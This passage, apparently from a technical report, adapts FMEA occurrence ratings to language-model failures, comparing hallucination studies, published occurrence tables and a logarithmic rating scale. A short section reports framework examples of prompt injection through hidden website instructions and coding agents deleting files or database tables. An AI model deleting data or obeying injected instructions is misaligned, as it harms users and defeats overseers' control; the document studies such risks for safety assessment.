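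Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested this by asking each of five models the same 100 orthodontics questions once. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a nonexistent bracket system, so any detailed answer that accepted it was wrong. Allaf and Ozcan classified hallucinations by what would happen if a clinician relied on them. An invented treatment protocol or an incorrect number could change the treatment, an invented appliance would waste time, and an untraceable citation would make the answer harder to check.

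Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained a hallucination of some kind, but only 65 (13.0%) contained one that could change treatment.

| Model | Any hallucination | Could change treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o change places. The gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 27 percentage points for any hallucination to 6 for serious hallucinations, and no two models differed significantly on the serious ones after correction for multiple comparisons. Ratios matter more on a logarithmic scale, and the ratio of the worst model's rate to the best model's rises from 1.4 for any hallucination to 1.6 for serious ones. All five models would have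 an occurrence rating of 10 for any hallucination and 9 for serious ones.

The total rate therefore ranked these models reasonably well but greatly overstated how often they made serious errors. Much of the total rate reflects how the models cite sources. Llama 3.3 gave 10.8 citations per answer and Claude Opus 4.5 gave 3.0, so Llama had more chances to give a bad one. In 78 answers, the only supposed hallucination was a citation that the researchers could not check because their database request failed.

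The 13% figure should not be applied to ordinary traffic. Serious errors occurred in 26.7% of answers to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of the others. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rules, which counted invented protocols only in the first group. Allaf and Ozcan set the severity levels themselves, after their main analysis, and no outside clinician graded the answers. Under the other definitions they tried, the share of serious errors ranged from 11.4% to 43.6%.

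### The tail of serious errors

*ERRORQUAKE*, a preprint by Wang (2026), uses a finer severity scale and more models. A language model wrote 10,000 factual queries in eight fields, including law, biology and finance, and 21 open-weight models (which anyone can download) answered them. Two other models graded each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication) in half-point steps.

Wang borrows a formula from the study of earthquakes, in which small events are much more common than large ones. If N is the number of errors with severity m or more, then log₁₀ N = a − b × m. The constant a reflects the total number of errors, and the slope b is how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. Each additional point of severity divides the count by 10ᵇ, which is 10 if b = 1 and about 3 if b = 0.5. With a lower b, serious errors make up a larger share of the errors to which the formula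 applies.

Using human-consensus scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but slopes whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Scores from the model judges gave 31 such pairs. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B. Both were wrong on 58.6% of queries, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had a slope of 0.655 and Ministral-14B had a slope of 1.122, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 makes more of the serious errors.

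Wang's counts do not support this. Errors of severity 3 or more came to 4,261 per million queries for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 4,260 for Ministral-14B. At severity 2.5 or more, Ministral-14B had the higher rate, 18,291 against 11,028 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The mismatch probably arises because Wang fits each model's slope above a cutoff chosen separately for that model. In the fits to the full data, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 covers all its errors, while the one for Ministral-14B covers only those of severity 2.5 or more. On the two-thirds-decade scale, the two models would have the same occurrence rating at every severity threshold in Wang's table.

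Wang also claims that models with similar error rates can differ tenfold in their rate of errors of severity 3 or more. In the same table, however, models whose error rates are within 5 percentage points of each other differ at most about 3.5-fold in that rate. The counts better support the weaker claim that a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer serious errors. Gemma-3-4B was wrong less often than Qwen3-Next-80B (39% against 59%) but made 19 times as many errors of severity 3 or more. This comparison is also rough, because the second judge failed on many answers from the smaller models.

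The judges were also too harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, they rated about five times as many answers severe as a human expert did. An overcount that large could raise an occurrence rating by one. When Wang reduced the nine severity levels to five, the new ranking of models by slope barely correlated with the old one (0.16). An FMEA uses the frequency of particular failures, so the counts are more useful for it than the slope.

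### A row for each severity level

The remedy for the mismatch is to give each severity level its own row and its own probability. Wang's counts for DeepSeek-V3.2 show what this looks like:

| Severity of the error | Per million queries | Occurrence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 (minor or moderate imprecision) | about 518,000 | 10 |
| 2 to below 2.5 (moderate error) | 58,396 | 9 |
| 2.5 to below 3 (substantial error) | 6,767 | 7 |
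| 3 to below 3.5 (major error) | 3,760 | 7 |
| 3.5 or more (fabrication) | 501 | 6 |

A single row for all errors would combine the severity of a fabrication with an occurrence rating of 10, although fabrications are over a thousand times rarer than errors in general. The rows must not overlap, so an answer with several errors belongs in the row for its worst one. The rows' probabilities then add up to the total error rate. Teams should check that total before they accept a set of rows as harmless, because any failure mode looks rare if it is split into enough rows.

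The main difficulty is getting enough data. The 501 per million comes from 2 answers among about 4,000, and if there had been only one, the rating would have fallen from 6 to 5. Someone also has to grade every error, preferably an expert in the subject. Wang tried to avoid part of this work by predicting the number of serious errors on hard queries from the slope on easy ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models and was too low for the other 17. In medicine, where severity matters most, few studies collect the necessary data. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analyzed risks to patient safety.

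### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Using two severity levels requires less data. In their tests of GPT-4 on clinical notes, Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. Assuming the error is left uncorrected keeps the chance of noticing it out of the severity rating, as the rule against double counting requires. Of the 191 hallucinations, 84 (44%) were major, so major hallucinations occurred in about 0.65% of sentences. Counting only these lowers the occurrence rating from 8 to 7.

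The doctors also found 1,712 omissions, which are relevant statements from the consultation missing from the note. Only 286 of them (17%) were major, and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That may be true of a single error, but omissions were nine times as common, so major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. An FMEA based only on the share of major errors would wrongly prioritize hallucinations, unless major hallucinations do much more damage than major omissions.

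A Japanese hospital that applied the same two levels to discharge summaries found a similar share of major errors. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports that 10 of 19 hallucinations were major, including 5 of the 6 outright fabrications. With so few cases, the true share could be well above or below half.

Asgari and colleagues then assessed the risk of major errors with a method modeled on those for medical devices, which combines the likelihood of an error with its consequence. The five categories of consequence depend on the number of patients as well as the injury, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". However, the method pairs the likelihood of the error with the consequence of the harm it might cause. It has no P2, so it treats an error that might cause an injury as if it always did. This is cautious, but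 it gives the same score to an error that clinicians nearly always catch and an equally frequent one that they nearly always miss. Two of the authors scored the errors, and all the authors worked for the company that makes the software.

The likelihood categories have their own problems. Asgari and colleagues define each one both by a percentage and by a number of errors per 25 notes. The last column converts that number into a percentage:

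| Likelihood | Stated percentage | Errors per 25 notes | Errors divided by 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 1% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Low | 10% | 2.5 | 10% |
| Medium | 10–60% | 7 | 28% |
| High | 60% | 15 | 60% |
| Very high | 90% | 22.5 | 90% |

The two definitions of "very low" differ by a factor of two. More importantly, one error in 25 notes is 4%, so an experiment can give a rating of "very low" only if the doctors find no errors. If 5% of notes contained an error, 28% of experiments would find none by chance. "Very low" also covers everything under 1%, a range that includes ratings 1 to 7 on the two-thirds-decade scale. Error rates of 1 in 200 notes and 1 in a million notes would be in the same category.

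## The published occurrence tables and where language-model rates fall on them

A team that doesn't want to invent its own likelihood categories can borrow an occurrence table from another industry, but it has to choose which one because the published tables differ. Carlson rates a faulty steering pump 5 for an occurrence of 1 in 2,000, but the same frequency could be rated anywhere from 3 to 6, depending on the table.

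### The numerical tables

iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference*, a help page for a process-analysis program, contains an older car-industry table that runs from 1 in 2 (rating 10) to 1 in 1,500,000 (rating 1). iGrafx credits AIAG but names no edition. The table probably dates from the manuals of 1993 or 1995, since the later ones have different figures. The program looks up the rating itself, so a user who enters 1 error in a sample of 20 gets a 7.

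The per-thousand table appears in *Severity, Occurrence, and Detection Criteria for Design FMEA*, a reference card from the consultancy Quality-One. The table gives failures per thousand vehicles or items over their design life. Quality-One last revised the card in April 2002, so it probably follows the 2001 AIAG edition.

AIAG's 2008 manual keeps the four highest rows of the per-thousand table and assigns lower failure rates to the rest. A rating of 4 means 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and a rating of 2 means 1 in a million. AIAG reserves a rating of 1 for failures that a preventive control has eliminated. Carlson's ratings of 5 for 1 in 2,000 and 3 for 1 in 100,000 match this table.

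Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) wrote the fourth table for radiotherapy clinics. *Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac*, a study of how often to test one type of treatment machine, lists the table's limits as percentages, from 0.01% for a rating of 1 to 5% for a rating of 9. The comparison below converts all four tables to the same form.

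| Rating | Older AIAG table | Per-thousand table | AIAG 2008 | TG-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 or more | 1 in 10 or more | more than 1 in 20 |
| 9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 8 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| 7 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
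| 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,500,000 | 1 in 100,000 or fewer | eliminated | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

The per-thousand and TG-100 columns are identical for ranks 3 to 9. They differ at the bottom of the scale, where the lowest rate in TG-100, the radiotherapy table, is ten times the lowest rate in the per-thousand column.

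Anderson (2001) reprints two more tables. The one from Dieter (2000) resembles the older AIAG table and runs from 1 in 2 to 1 in a million. The one from McDermott (1996) goes down to 1 in 500 million and has a second column based on time, which gives a daily failure a 10 and a yearly failure a 4. McDermott's two columns can agree only at a particular volume of work. The probability column gives one failure in 16,667 events a 4, but at that rate an assistant handling 600,000 queries a day would fail 36 times a day, which is a 10 in the time column.

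A failure rate of 1 in 2,000 scores 3 on the per-thousand and TG-100 tables, 4 on the older AIAG table, 5 on the 2008 table and on Dieter's, and 6 on McDermott's. If a worksheet gives occurrence ratings without naming the table, readers cannot recover even the approximate failure rate.

### The verbal criteria of 2019

In 2019, AIAG and the VDA, the German car industry's association, published a joint handbook that describes the occurrence ratings mainly in words and offers failure rates as an alternative. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), a training course on the handbook, reproduces the verbal criteria for design FMEA. A rating of 10 covers the first application of a new technology anywhere, with no operating experience. A rating of 5 covers small changes to an earlier design that uses proven technology, and a 2 covers an almost identical mature design with long field experience.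 A rating of 1 requires a design in which the cause of the failure cannot occur.

These criteria concern the history of a design and the quality of its prevention controls. A language model's failure modes all share one history, even though some may be 100,000 times as frequent as others. A team that followed the wording closely would probably give most of them the same high rating. Omnex adds that ratings from 7 to 10 can drop after validation, so a team could use counts of wrong answers at that point.

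An occurrence rating of 1 seems unachievable for anything the model writes freely. The pharmacy might achieve it for invented doses by having an ordinary program copy the dose from the leaflet into the answer, so that the model never writes the figure itself. The program could still copy the wrong figure, and that failure would need its own row in the FMEA.

The verbal criteria are more useful before launch, when a team may have no failure counts from real traffic and little reason to trust the counts from its tests. But the resulting ratings are hard to compare. Omnex calls them subjective and advises against comparing one team's with another's, even for products that appear identical. Two teams that measure a language model's failure rate on the same mix of queries can compare their results directly, so they would lose information by converting them into verbal ratings.

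### How wide the bands are

Under Carlson's rule, a rate that falls between two rows gets the higher rating. Each band therefore starts just above the rate in the row below and ends at the rate in its own row. On the per-thousand table, for example, the band for a rating of 9 runs from 1 in 50 to 1 in 20. Its band ratio is 2.5, and the base-10 logarithm of 2.5 gives a width of 0.40 decades. The same calculation gives the following widths:

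| Rating | Older AIAG table | Per-thousand table | AIAG 2008 | TG-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no lower limit | 0.30 |
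| 1 | no lower limit | no lower limit | no band | no lower limit |

The band for a rating of 10 extends up to a probability of 1. On the per-thousand and 2008 tables, the row for 10 lists 10%, but rounding up makes the band start just above 5%. If a team instead reads the row literally and gives a 9 to everything from 5% to just under 10%, its top band still spans a factor of ten, from 10% to 100%.

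On the per-thousand table, the six steps from 4 to 10 cover failure rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹, while the three steps from 1 to 4 cover an equally wide hundredfold range, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³. The same tenfold reduction can therefore change the rating by different amounts. A reduction from 1% lowers the rating by three, from 7 to 4, while a reduction from 1 in 10,000 lowers it by one, from 2 to 1. A reduction from 60% to 6% doesn't change the rating, because both figures rate 10.

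The TG-100 table is the most regular of the four. Its limits follow the pattern 1, 2, 5, 10, so every band except the first and last is 0.3 or 0.4 decades wide. These narrow bands limit the table's range, and ratings 2 to 9 together cover only 2.7 decades. In McDermott's less regular table, the band for a rating of 4 is two decades wide and the band for 5 is only 0.22 decades wide.

### Five failure modes on six tables

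Suppose an assistant has five failure modes, A to E, with per-query probabilities of 0.30, 0.12, 0.015, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Rounding up between rows gives them these ratings:

| Failure mode | Probability (p) | Older AIAG | Per-thousand | AIAG 2008 | TG-100 | Dieter | McDermott |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 0.12 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 0.015 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
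| D | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The older AIAG table and Dieter's were written for manufactured parts, but they cover this wide range of rates and give the five failure modes five different ratings. The 2008 table goes down to one in a million and gives only A and B the same rating. The range of the car-industry tables is therefore not the main problem. The radiotherapy table, however, does not distinguish between the lowest rates, so E could become 50 times as frequent and still be rated 1.

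The more common problem is saturation at the top of the scale. A is two and a half times as frequent as B, but both rate 10 on three of the six tables. This makes sense for manufacturing, where defect rates are usually much lower. Omnex gives an average defect rate of 0.23% for the car industry and 2% for aerospace, and says that many car makers are below 20 defects per million. On the per-thousand table, these defect rates get ratings of 6, 8 and at most 2. A manufacturer with faults in a tenth of its parts must act at once and probably has little use for a rating that distinguishes 12% from 30%, but a developer whose model fails that often may still want to know whether the next version is better.

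A team that wants to use a published table unaltered for a language model would do better with the older AIAG table than with either of AIAG's later ones, at least for frequent failures, because the older table distinguishes between higher failure rates. It has separate ratings for 1 in 2, 1 in 3 and 1 in 8, all of which rate 10 on the per-thousand table. Its bands also widen fairly steadily towards the lower rates, from about 0.4 decades to 1.

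The unit remains a problem even on a table with enough range. The per-thousand table labels a rating of 1 "Remote: Failure is unlikely". E has that rating, but in the earlier example of a busy assistant, a failure with the same probability occurred 200 times a day. A team that borrows the numbers should replace "per item over the design life" with "per query" and drop the verbal labels.

Two standards with fewer levels separate the same failure modes less well. MIL-STD-882E, the American military standard for system safety, gives example levels with lower bounds of 10⁻¹ (frequent), 10⁻² (probable), 10⁻³ (occasional) and 10⁻⁶ (remote). On this scale, A and B are frequent, C is probable, and D and E are remote. ISO/TR 24971, the guidance for applying ISO 14971 to medical devices, gives an example in which rates of 10⁻³ or higher are frequent and each decade below that, down to 10⁻⁶, has its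 own level. On that scale, A, B and C are frequent, D is probable and E is remote.

### Measured rates

A measured rate depends on what counts as a hallucination as well as on the mix of queries. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) defines separate risks for intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material the source does not support. An answer can contain both, so the overall risk can be less than the sum of the two.

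The mix of questions can change a model's error rate enough to change its occurrence rating. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) measured hallucination rates for four models on three sets of questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17% of questions from FreshQA, whose answers can change over time, and on 18% from an extended version of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Its rate was 28% on HotpotQA, where a correct answer requires facts from more than one article. The ratio of 28% to 17% is 1.65, or 0.22 decades. Where a table's bands are 0.3 decades wide, a change this large would usually alter the rating.

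On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 hallucinated on 55% of questions, Mistral on 51% and Llama 3 on 50%. All these rates, including GPT-4's, get an occurrence rating of 10 on the per-thousand table. On the older AIAG table, GPT-4's three rates get a 9 and the other models' HotpotQA rates get a 10, so GPT-4 at least gets a better rating there. All four models are long out of date, and newer ones may have very different rates on the same questions.

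Lower rates appear in the studies of clinical notes, orthodontics and factual queries. The table below lists them with the benchmark results and shows where each rate falls on the per-thousand occurrence table.

| Decade | Measured rate | Unit and mix | Per-thousand rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ to 1 | 17% to 55% with a hallucination (*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations*) | Questions from three benchmarks | 10 |
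| 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1.8% with an error that could change treatment (Allaf and Ozcan) | Orthodontics questions with no invented element | 8 |
| 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1.47% with a hallucination (Asgari and colleagues) | Sentences in clinical notes | 8 |
| 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 0.43% with a major error or worse (Wang, DeepSeek-V3.2) | Factual queries written by a model | 6 |
| 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 0.0501% with a fabrication (Wang, DeepSeek-V3.2) | The same queries | 4 |

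The rates are not directly comparable because they come from different models and tasks, one counts sentences instead of answers, and the two lowest depend on how severe an error must be before it counts. The lowest rate, 501 per million, rounds up to an occurrence rating of 4, whereas 500 per million would rate 3.

None of these studies randomly sampled its inputs from a deployed assistant's traffic. A team can therefore use their rates to judge what is plausible for a failure mode, but should not copy them into a worksheet as the rate for its own product.

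The studies are also too small to measure very rare failures. The largest sample in the table is the 12,999 sentences of clinical notes, where a single error would have given a rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁵. Counting errors in a sample of that size can't produce a nonzero rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, where E lies. For failures that rare, whether the team has any basis for its rate matters more than which table it uses.

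### Likelihood ratings in AI risk analyses

Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (SAE International, 2025) applies process FMEA to the development of machine-learning systems. It lists failure modes and remedies for each stage of development and provides a partly completed template. Because it analyzes stages rather than answers, an occurrence rating for the data-labeling stage can't be used as a per-query probability. One labeling mistake might cause wrong answers to thousands of queries or to none. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, introduces severity, occurrence and detection criteria specifically for machine learning.

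The likelihood scale in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework applies to failures in the finished system. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the framework for organizations that use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching the web or running code with little supervision. An organization rates each risk from 1 to 5 on impact and on likelihood, then requires explicit controls for the risks that reach its chosen thresholds on both scales.

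Khoo and colleagues' worked examples use two imaginary systems. One, called Researcher, searches the web and writes reports. They give hallucination a likelihood of 5 because several studies have found that language models have a strong tendency to hallucinate. They also give a 5 to malicious instructions hidden in websites, because such attacks have worked in practice and require no access to the system. Disclosing personal information gets a 3, because researchers have used attacks to make language models do it but have not shown that these attacks work on agents that search the web.

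The other system, Vibe Coder, writes and runs web applications for people who can't program. Khoo and colleagues rate its likelihood of deleting files or database tables as 4 on a five-point scale because similar coding tools have done so, but they also describe this failure as relatively rare and hard to reproduce. That rating is odd if the scale measures frequency.

The ratings seem to depend more on how convincingly someone has demonstrated a failure than on how often it happens. A demonstration proves that a failure is possible, but its probability could still be 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. There is a good case for rating deliberate attacks this way, because an attacker can keep trying until the agent fails, so the failure rate in ordinary traffic may be a poor guide to the risk. That argument doesn't apply to hallucinations in ordinary reports, which evaluators can count.

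With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 of the 38 risks that apply to Researcher require controls. A failure with a high impact but a likelihood of 3 would not be among them. If the organization later found that failure in 5% of reports, the framework would have no rule for deciding whether 5% is a 3 or a 4 on its five-level scale.

Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt FMEA to a different task, deciding which alarms from automatic monitors a person should investigate. Their method combines severity, probability and exposure, where exposure covers how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They tested it on 220 runs of an agent system that processed synthetic audit documents. The monitors produced 10,453 findings, and the method sent 243 of them to people.

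In this experiment, however, Boston and colleagues sorted the findings by severity alone. They argue that probability is useful only when an analyst can see how failures recur across versions of a system, which is impossible with a single test system. They could still have calculated how often each alarm occurred within the test, but their results show why that would have been risky.

Two monitors raised alarms in every run, a frequency that rates 10 on all six tables. One correctly detected that the system treated every document as an invoice. The other reported missing documents that had never existed, because the test software had counted hidden macOS files as documents, giving an expected total of 20 instead of 10. This mistake produced 220 of the 243 findings that the method sent to people. An analyst therefore needs to check a sample of the alarms before converting alarm rates into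 occurrence ratings.

Khoo and colleagues' likelihood scores and Boston and colleagues' sorting don't use measured failure rates, and neither is a full FMEA of a product built on a language model. *A risk assessment of automated treatment planning and recommendations for clinical deployment* offers a closer parallel from other medical software, an FMEA of a program that plans radiotherapy automatically. Two of its highest-ranked failure modes are algorithm errors that put parts of the machine in the wrong position, and both have an occurrence rating of 10. Another algorithm error, which misidentifies the point where the beams should meet, has a rating of 4. If those ratings follow the TG-100 table, a 10 means a failure rate of more than 5% and a 4 means one between 0.05% and 0.1%. The analysts therefore gave different occurrence ratings to errors of a single program, which would be difficult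 under the verbal criteria of 2019.

### Ratings looked up from counts

Some radiotherapy teams calculate occurrence ratings from measurements. *Is a weekly qualitative picket fence test sufficient?* analyzes 16,855 weekly tests on 11 machines between 2014 and 2021. The tests check the movable metal leaves that shape the radiation beam. For each failure mode, the researchers divided the number of failed tests by the total number of tests and looked up the occurrence rating for that percentage in a table. They still relied on expert judgment to rate detection, giving it a 4 for monthly tests and a 2 for weekly ones.

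*Determining the quality control frequency of an MR‐linac* also bases its occurrence ratings on failure frequencies. It gives failures that were never observed in more than ten years of tests a 2 instead of a 1, which is sensible because a record without failures does not prove that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Other clinics use error counts only informally. *Using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* describes a team that checked about 5,000 treatment plans and found 210 errors, or 4.2 per 100 checks. Team members saw how often each error had occurred before rating its frequency, but they did not formally tie the ratings to the counts. This leaves room for judgment where the records are incomplete, but it also means that a reader can't convert a rating back to a frequency, even with the TG-100 table.

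AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* allows for such differences, stating that no perfect score exists and that two groups may reasonably produce different analyses because each score is relative to the department's own practice. The differences become a problem when results are combined. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected 475 high-risk failure modes with risk priority numbers, but the studies used different scales and definitions, and the review warns against using the published values for any analysis. Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) likewise describe their expert-scored FMEA of proton therapy as "semi-quantitative, not probabilistic" in *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*.

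A team with a language model can often count failures, as the researchers with 16,855 tests did. If the team records the number of failures, the number of answers checked and the name of the table in its worksheet, a reader can convert the rating to any other scale.

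## Building a logarithmic occurrence scale

The published tables cover per-query rates unevenly because they were designed for manufactured parts and clinics. A team that has measured its own probabilities can space the ratings to suit them, usually on a logarithmic scale, where every band between the two ends has the same band ratio. Each step up the scale then multiplies the failure rate by the same factor.

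### Why equal ratios

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, divides the range from 0 to 100 into five linear levels, each 20 wide, and into five logarithmic levels, which end at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. If these numbers are percentages, both scales cover failure modes A to E from the comparison of published tables (probabilities 0.30, 0.12, 0.015, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁶). The linear scale puts A in level 2 and the other four in level 1, although B is 60,000 times as frequent as E. The logarithmic scale puts A and B in level 5, C in level 4, D in level 2 and E in level 1. Krisper adds that a linear scale with steps of 0.1 over the same range would need 1,000 levels.

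Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argues for the same logarithmic spacing in risk matrices, which are grids of a hazard's likelihood against its consequences. Levine uses a hypothetical example to show that logarithmic axes separate hazards better when their risks differ by large factors. The example supports logarithmic spacing in general but not a particular band ratio. Krisper would go further and replace ordinal scales with calculations on the probabilities. Logarithmic bands are for teams that still need a number from 1 to 10 in the worksheet.

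### The general rule

Let p₀ be the lowest limit on the scale and b the band ratio. Rating 1 covers every probability below p₀. Rating 2 runs from p₀ to p₀ × b, rating 3 from there to p₀ × b², and so on. If p lies k whole bands above p₀, then

p₀ × bᵏ ≤ p < p₀ × bᵏ⁺¹

and its rating is 2 + k. Dividing by p₀ and taking logarithms gives

k ≤ log(p/p₀) / log b < k + 1

so k is the middle expression rounded down to a whole number. Mathematicians call this rounding the floor, which gives the rule:

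O = 2 + floor(log(p/p₀) / log b)

The rule applies when p is at least p₀. Below p₀ the rating is 1, and any result above 10 becomes 10. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter, because changing the base multiplies both logarithms by the same factor.

### The two-thirds-decade scale

To apply the rule, a team must choose the range of the scale and the number of bands. The two-thirds-decade scale covers the six decades of probability from one in a million to 1. Rating 1 covers everything below that range, which leaves nine ratings for the six decades. The band ratio b must therefore satisfy b⁹ = 10⁶, so b = 10^(2/3), or about 4.64.

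Three bands span exactly two decades, so every third limit is a power of ten. The last column of the table gives the number of failures at each limit for the earlier example of an assistant that answers 600,000 queries a day.

| Rating | From | To just below | Lower limit as a fraction | Failures per day at 600,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | none | under 0.6 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 to 2.8 |
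| 3 | 4.64 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 215,000 | 2.8 to 13 |
| 4 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 46,400 | 13 to 60 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 60 to 279 |
| 6 | 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 2,150 | 279 to 1,290 |
| 7 | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 1 in 464 | 1,290 to 6,000 |
| 8 | 10⁻² | 0.0464 | 1 in 100 | 6,000 to 27,800 |
| 9 | 0.0464 | 0.215 | 1 in 21.5 | 27,800 to 129,000 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 1 (included) | 1 in 4.64 | 129,000 to 600,000 |

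For failure mode D, p/p₀ is 3 × 10⁻⁴ divided by 10⁻⁶, or 300. The base-10 logarithm of 300 is 2.48, and that of b is 0.667. The quotient is 3.72, which rounds down to 3, so D has a rating of 5. The same steps give the other ratings:

| Failure mode | Probability (p) | log(p/p₀) / log b | Two-thirds-decade rating | Per-thousand rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 8.22 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 0.12 | 7.62 | 9 | 10 |
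| C | 0.015 | 6.26 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.72 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.45 | 2 | 1 |

The new scale separates A from B and moves E out of the lowest band. Differences between ratings also have a consistent meaning, since a hundredfold reduction in the error rate lowers the rating by exactly three anywhere above 10⁻⁶. On the per-thousand table, the change depends on the starting rate.

The two-thirds-decade scale loses detail between about 0.05% and 5%, where the per-thousand table has most of its bands. If a better prompt reduced a failure rate from 0.9% to 0.3%, the per-thousand rating would fall from 7 to 6, but the two-thirds-decade rating would stay at 7.

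The different ratings for A and B are also partly due to chance. Two probabilities are certain to get different ratings only if the larger is at least 4.64 times the smaller. A is only 2.5 times as frequent as B, but the limit of 0.215 happens to lie between them.

A team that finds limits such as 4.64 × 10⁻⁴ awkward can round 4.64 to 5 and 2.15 to 2. The ratio between adjacent limits is then 4 or 5, which is close enough to equal for most purposes, and the ratings of A to E stay the same.

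### Where the scale begins and ends

Most published tables start their highest rating at or below 10%. A team could copy this by rating everything from 10⁻¹ upwards as 10 and dividing the five decades below it among ratings 2 to 9. The band ratio would be 10^(5/8), or 4.22, and each band would be 0.625 decades wide instead of 0.667. C, D and E would keep their ratings of 8, 5 and 2, but A and B would both rate 10, so the team would lose a useful distinction in exchange for bands that are 6% narrower.

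Such a cap makes sense for equipment that nobody would accept with a failure rate above 10%. The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 stop at that rate. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for British safety inspectors, uses "sub-SIL" for functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. A language model may well fail on more than 10% of queries, so its scale should distinguish between rates above that level.

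A logarithmic scale never reaches zero, so its lowest rating has to be open-ended, however many bands a team adds. On the two-thirds-decade scale, error probabilities of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹⁰ both rate 1, but at 100 million queries a day, the first means ten failures a day and the second means one every 100 days.

The right p₀ therefore depends on traffic. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) considers an image classifier that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. To fail no more than once in 1,000 hours, the loosest numerical target in aviation, it would need an error probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per image. On a scale that starts at 10⁻⁶, a classifier that met this target would get the same rating as one that missed it by a factor of 30. Lowering p₀ to 10⁻⁸ would separate them, but nine bands would then have to cover eight decades, which would raise the band ratio to 7.7.

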